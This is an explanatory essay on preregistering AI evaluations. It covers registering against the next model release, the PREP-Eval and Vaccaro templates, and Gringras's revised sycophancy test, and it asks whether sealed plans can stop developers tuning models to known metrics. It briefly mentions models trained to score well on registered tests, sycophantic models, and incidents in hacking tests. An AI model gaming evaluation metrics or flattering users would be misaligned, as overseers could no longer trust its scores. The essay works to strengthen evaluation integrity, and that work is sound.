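Selective reporting is very tempting because results can vary so much. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect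 is general.

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying until something works. Both sides have a point, because cheap experiments make it more valuable to commit to a plan but also make it harder to prove that researchers did so before seeing the results.

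### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) offers a way to restore that proof when researchers use a language model as a measuring tool, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researchers develop their procedure on existing models and register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the study on the first eligible model to come out. They cannot have tuned the procedure to that model, because they had no access to it.

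Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested the idea by trying to produce two false findings. In one task, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days to judge on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the person should have eaten less on the second day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompt, examples and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

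| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| False findings as a share of all usable results | 12% | 24% |

The last row, which can be calculated from the published scores, gives a baseline for the row above it. In the food task, 27% of the false findings carried over, but 24% of all usable results were false findings, so choosing a configuration because it had worked on one model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next. In the review task, 26% carried over compared with a baseline of 12%, so some of the advantage remained.

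The protocol cannot prevent false findings that arise by chance, and the low threshold in the food task makes them common. A model guessing at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in 31% of attempts. A stricter threshold would make such findings rarer.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. Seven cases from one pair of models give only a rough estimate, but it agrees with the larger sample.

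The method held up fairly well when researchers chose configurations more strategically. When they registered the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the false findings failed to carry over. The method also detected real effects, which Thomas, Gligorić and Shah created by resampling the food diaries, about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The drawback was a median wait of about ten days for the next release.

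A researcher determined to cheat could secretly register several plans and publish only the one that worked. If each plan independently has a 27% chance of carrying over, the chance that at least one of four will is 72%. Registries can make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks plans that are nearly identical, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) eventually makes every registration public.

Waiting for the next model does not work when a developer is testing its own models. Outsiders cannot use the next model before its release, but the developer may have been testing versions of it for months and also decides when to release it. Registering before training begins would not solve the problem, because the developer could then train the model to do well on the registered test.

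A plan's date is useful evidence only if whoever committed to the plan did not yet have both the model and the questions. A developer could finalize its model first and let outsiders write the questions afterwards. Or an independent evaluator could register a test before the model comes out and run it on the day of release.

### Plans designed for AI evaluations

Vaccaro proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents. Under it, researchers would record the exact model version, every prompt in full, the settings, the retry limits and how refusals are handled. They would also name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If they intend to show that a result holds across several models or prompts, they would list all of those models or prompts in advance and report the results for each one.

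Two parts of the template address the problem of researchers running the test before registering it. Researchers must declare that they have not begun collecting data, and they must disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying fifteen prompts may be legitimate, but readers should know that the registered prompt was the best of fifteen. Publishing the code would not reveal how many were tried, since it normally shows only the version that worked. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, though a written record makes lying riskier.

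*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader protocol that covers any AI evaluation. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and registers the plan before running anything. If the team discovers a problem, it may return to an earlier stage but has to document and justify the change. Carro and colleagues expect the protocol to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, though it also suits large developers. They demonstrate it on six use cases, which can show that it is practical but not that it reduces selective reporting.

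Carro and colleagues give a good reason to extend such plans to the largest developers. They found that recent system cards contain very little information about why the developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others without reporting them. A registered list would provide both kinds of information. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks, but there is no generally established protocol for conducting them.

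Preregistration appears to be rare so far. Gringras wrote in October 2026 that it is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. In the shared record in *Evaluation Cards*, the field for a registered plan was empty for every benchmark.

### Changing a faulty plan

Gringras's study of how scaffolds affect safety scores shows why researchers sometimes have to depart from a plan. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. A model that answers such a question correctly hasn't resisted any pressure to flatter the user. If Gringras had followed the plan exactly, the study would have reported thousands of results about factual knowledge as results about sycophancy.

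Instead, Gringras registered an addendum with 500 new questions, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can go along with it or not. The change mattered because some of the largest differences between models came from the new questions. Gringras also made it after early data collection had begun, when a researcher could most easily replace an inconvenient test.

The change is easier to trust because the reason for it concerns the content of the questions, which anyone can check without knowing the scores. Gringras also kept the old questions as a comparison test without safety content and published those results, so readers can see what the replacement changed. The disclosure could have been clearer, since Gringras explains the change in the text but omits it from the table of departures from the plan. That table lists nine other items, including the addition of a sixth model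 and an answer-length limit that was wrong because of a configuration error.

A similar study without a registered plan might have had just as many changes, and readers would not have known about them. A long list of declared changes is therefore not by itself a sign of poor research. Even Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their study of outcome switching, and disclosed this.

Researchers also need to be free to report findings they did not plan to look for. A rule that only registered metrics count would have excluded the incidents in hacking tests that led Anthropic to raise its risk assessment for Mythos 5.1. Vaccaro's solution is to label unplanned findings as exploratory and confirm them in a new study. For safety, it would be reasonable for developers to confirm an unexpected improvement before advertising it, but an unexpected sign of danger may justify delaying a release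 without waiting for confirmation.

### Bad metrics chosen in advance

Sahoo and Shenk's legal model would have passed a preregistered test that used the wrong primary metric. If a developer had registered citations per response, the test would have shown a real tenfold increase without any switching of metrics. Registration would have shown only that the developer chose the metric before seeing the scores.

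Choosing metrics in advance also wouldn't remove errors that the metrics share. Even if the organizers of the WMT25 translation competition had registered their five metrics and the formula for combining them, the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic would still have put the wrong systems at the top.

Making the list of metrics public may worsen overoptimization. A developer can tune its model to every registered metric, follow the plan, and report every score accurately, even if users would notice no improvement.

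An independent evaluator could reduce the risk that a developer tunes its model to metrics chosen in advance by keeping the plan sealed. Some registries let researchers keep a dated plan hidden for a time and publish it later. The developer would not know which metrics to tune for, and the evaluator could later prove that it chose them before the model was scored. This would combine the secrecy that Manheim discusses with protection against an evaluator who picks metrics to suit a conclusion.

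Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors define their own metrics and protect them from gaming. But they note that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. A sealed plan would therefore need a guarantee that the evaluator may publish the results, whatever they are.
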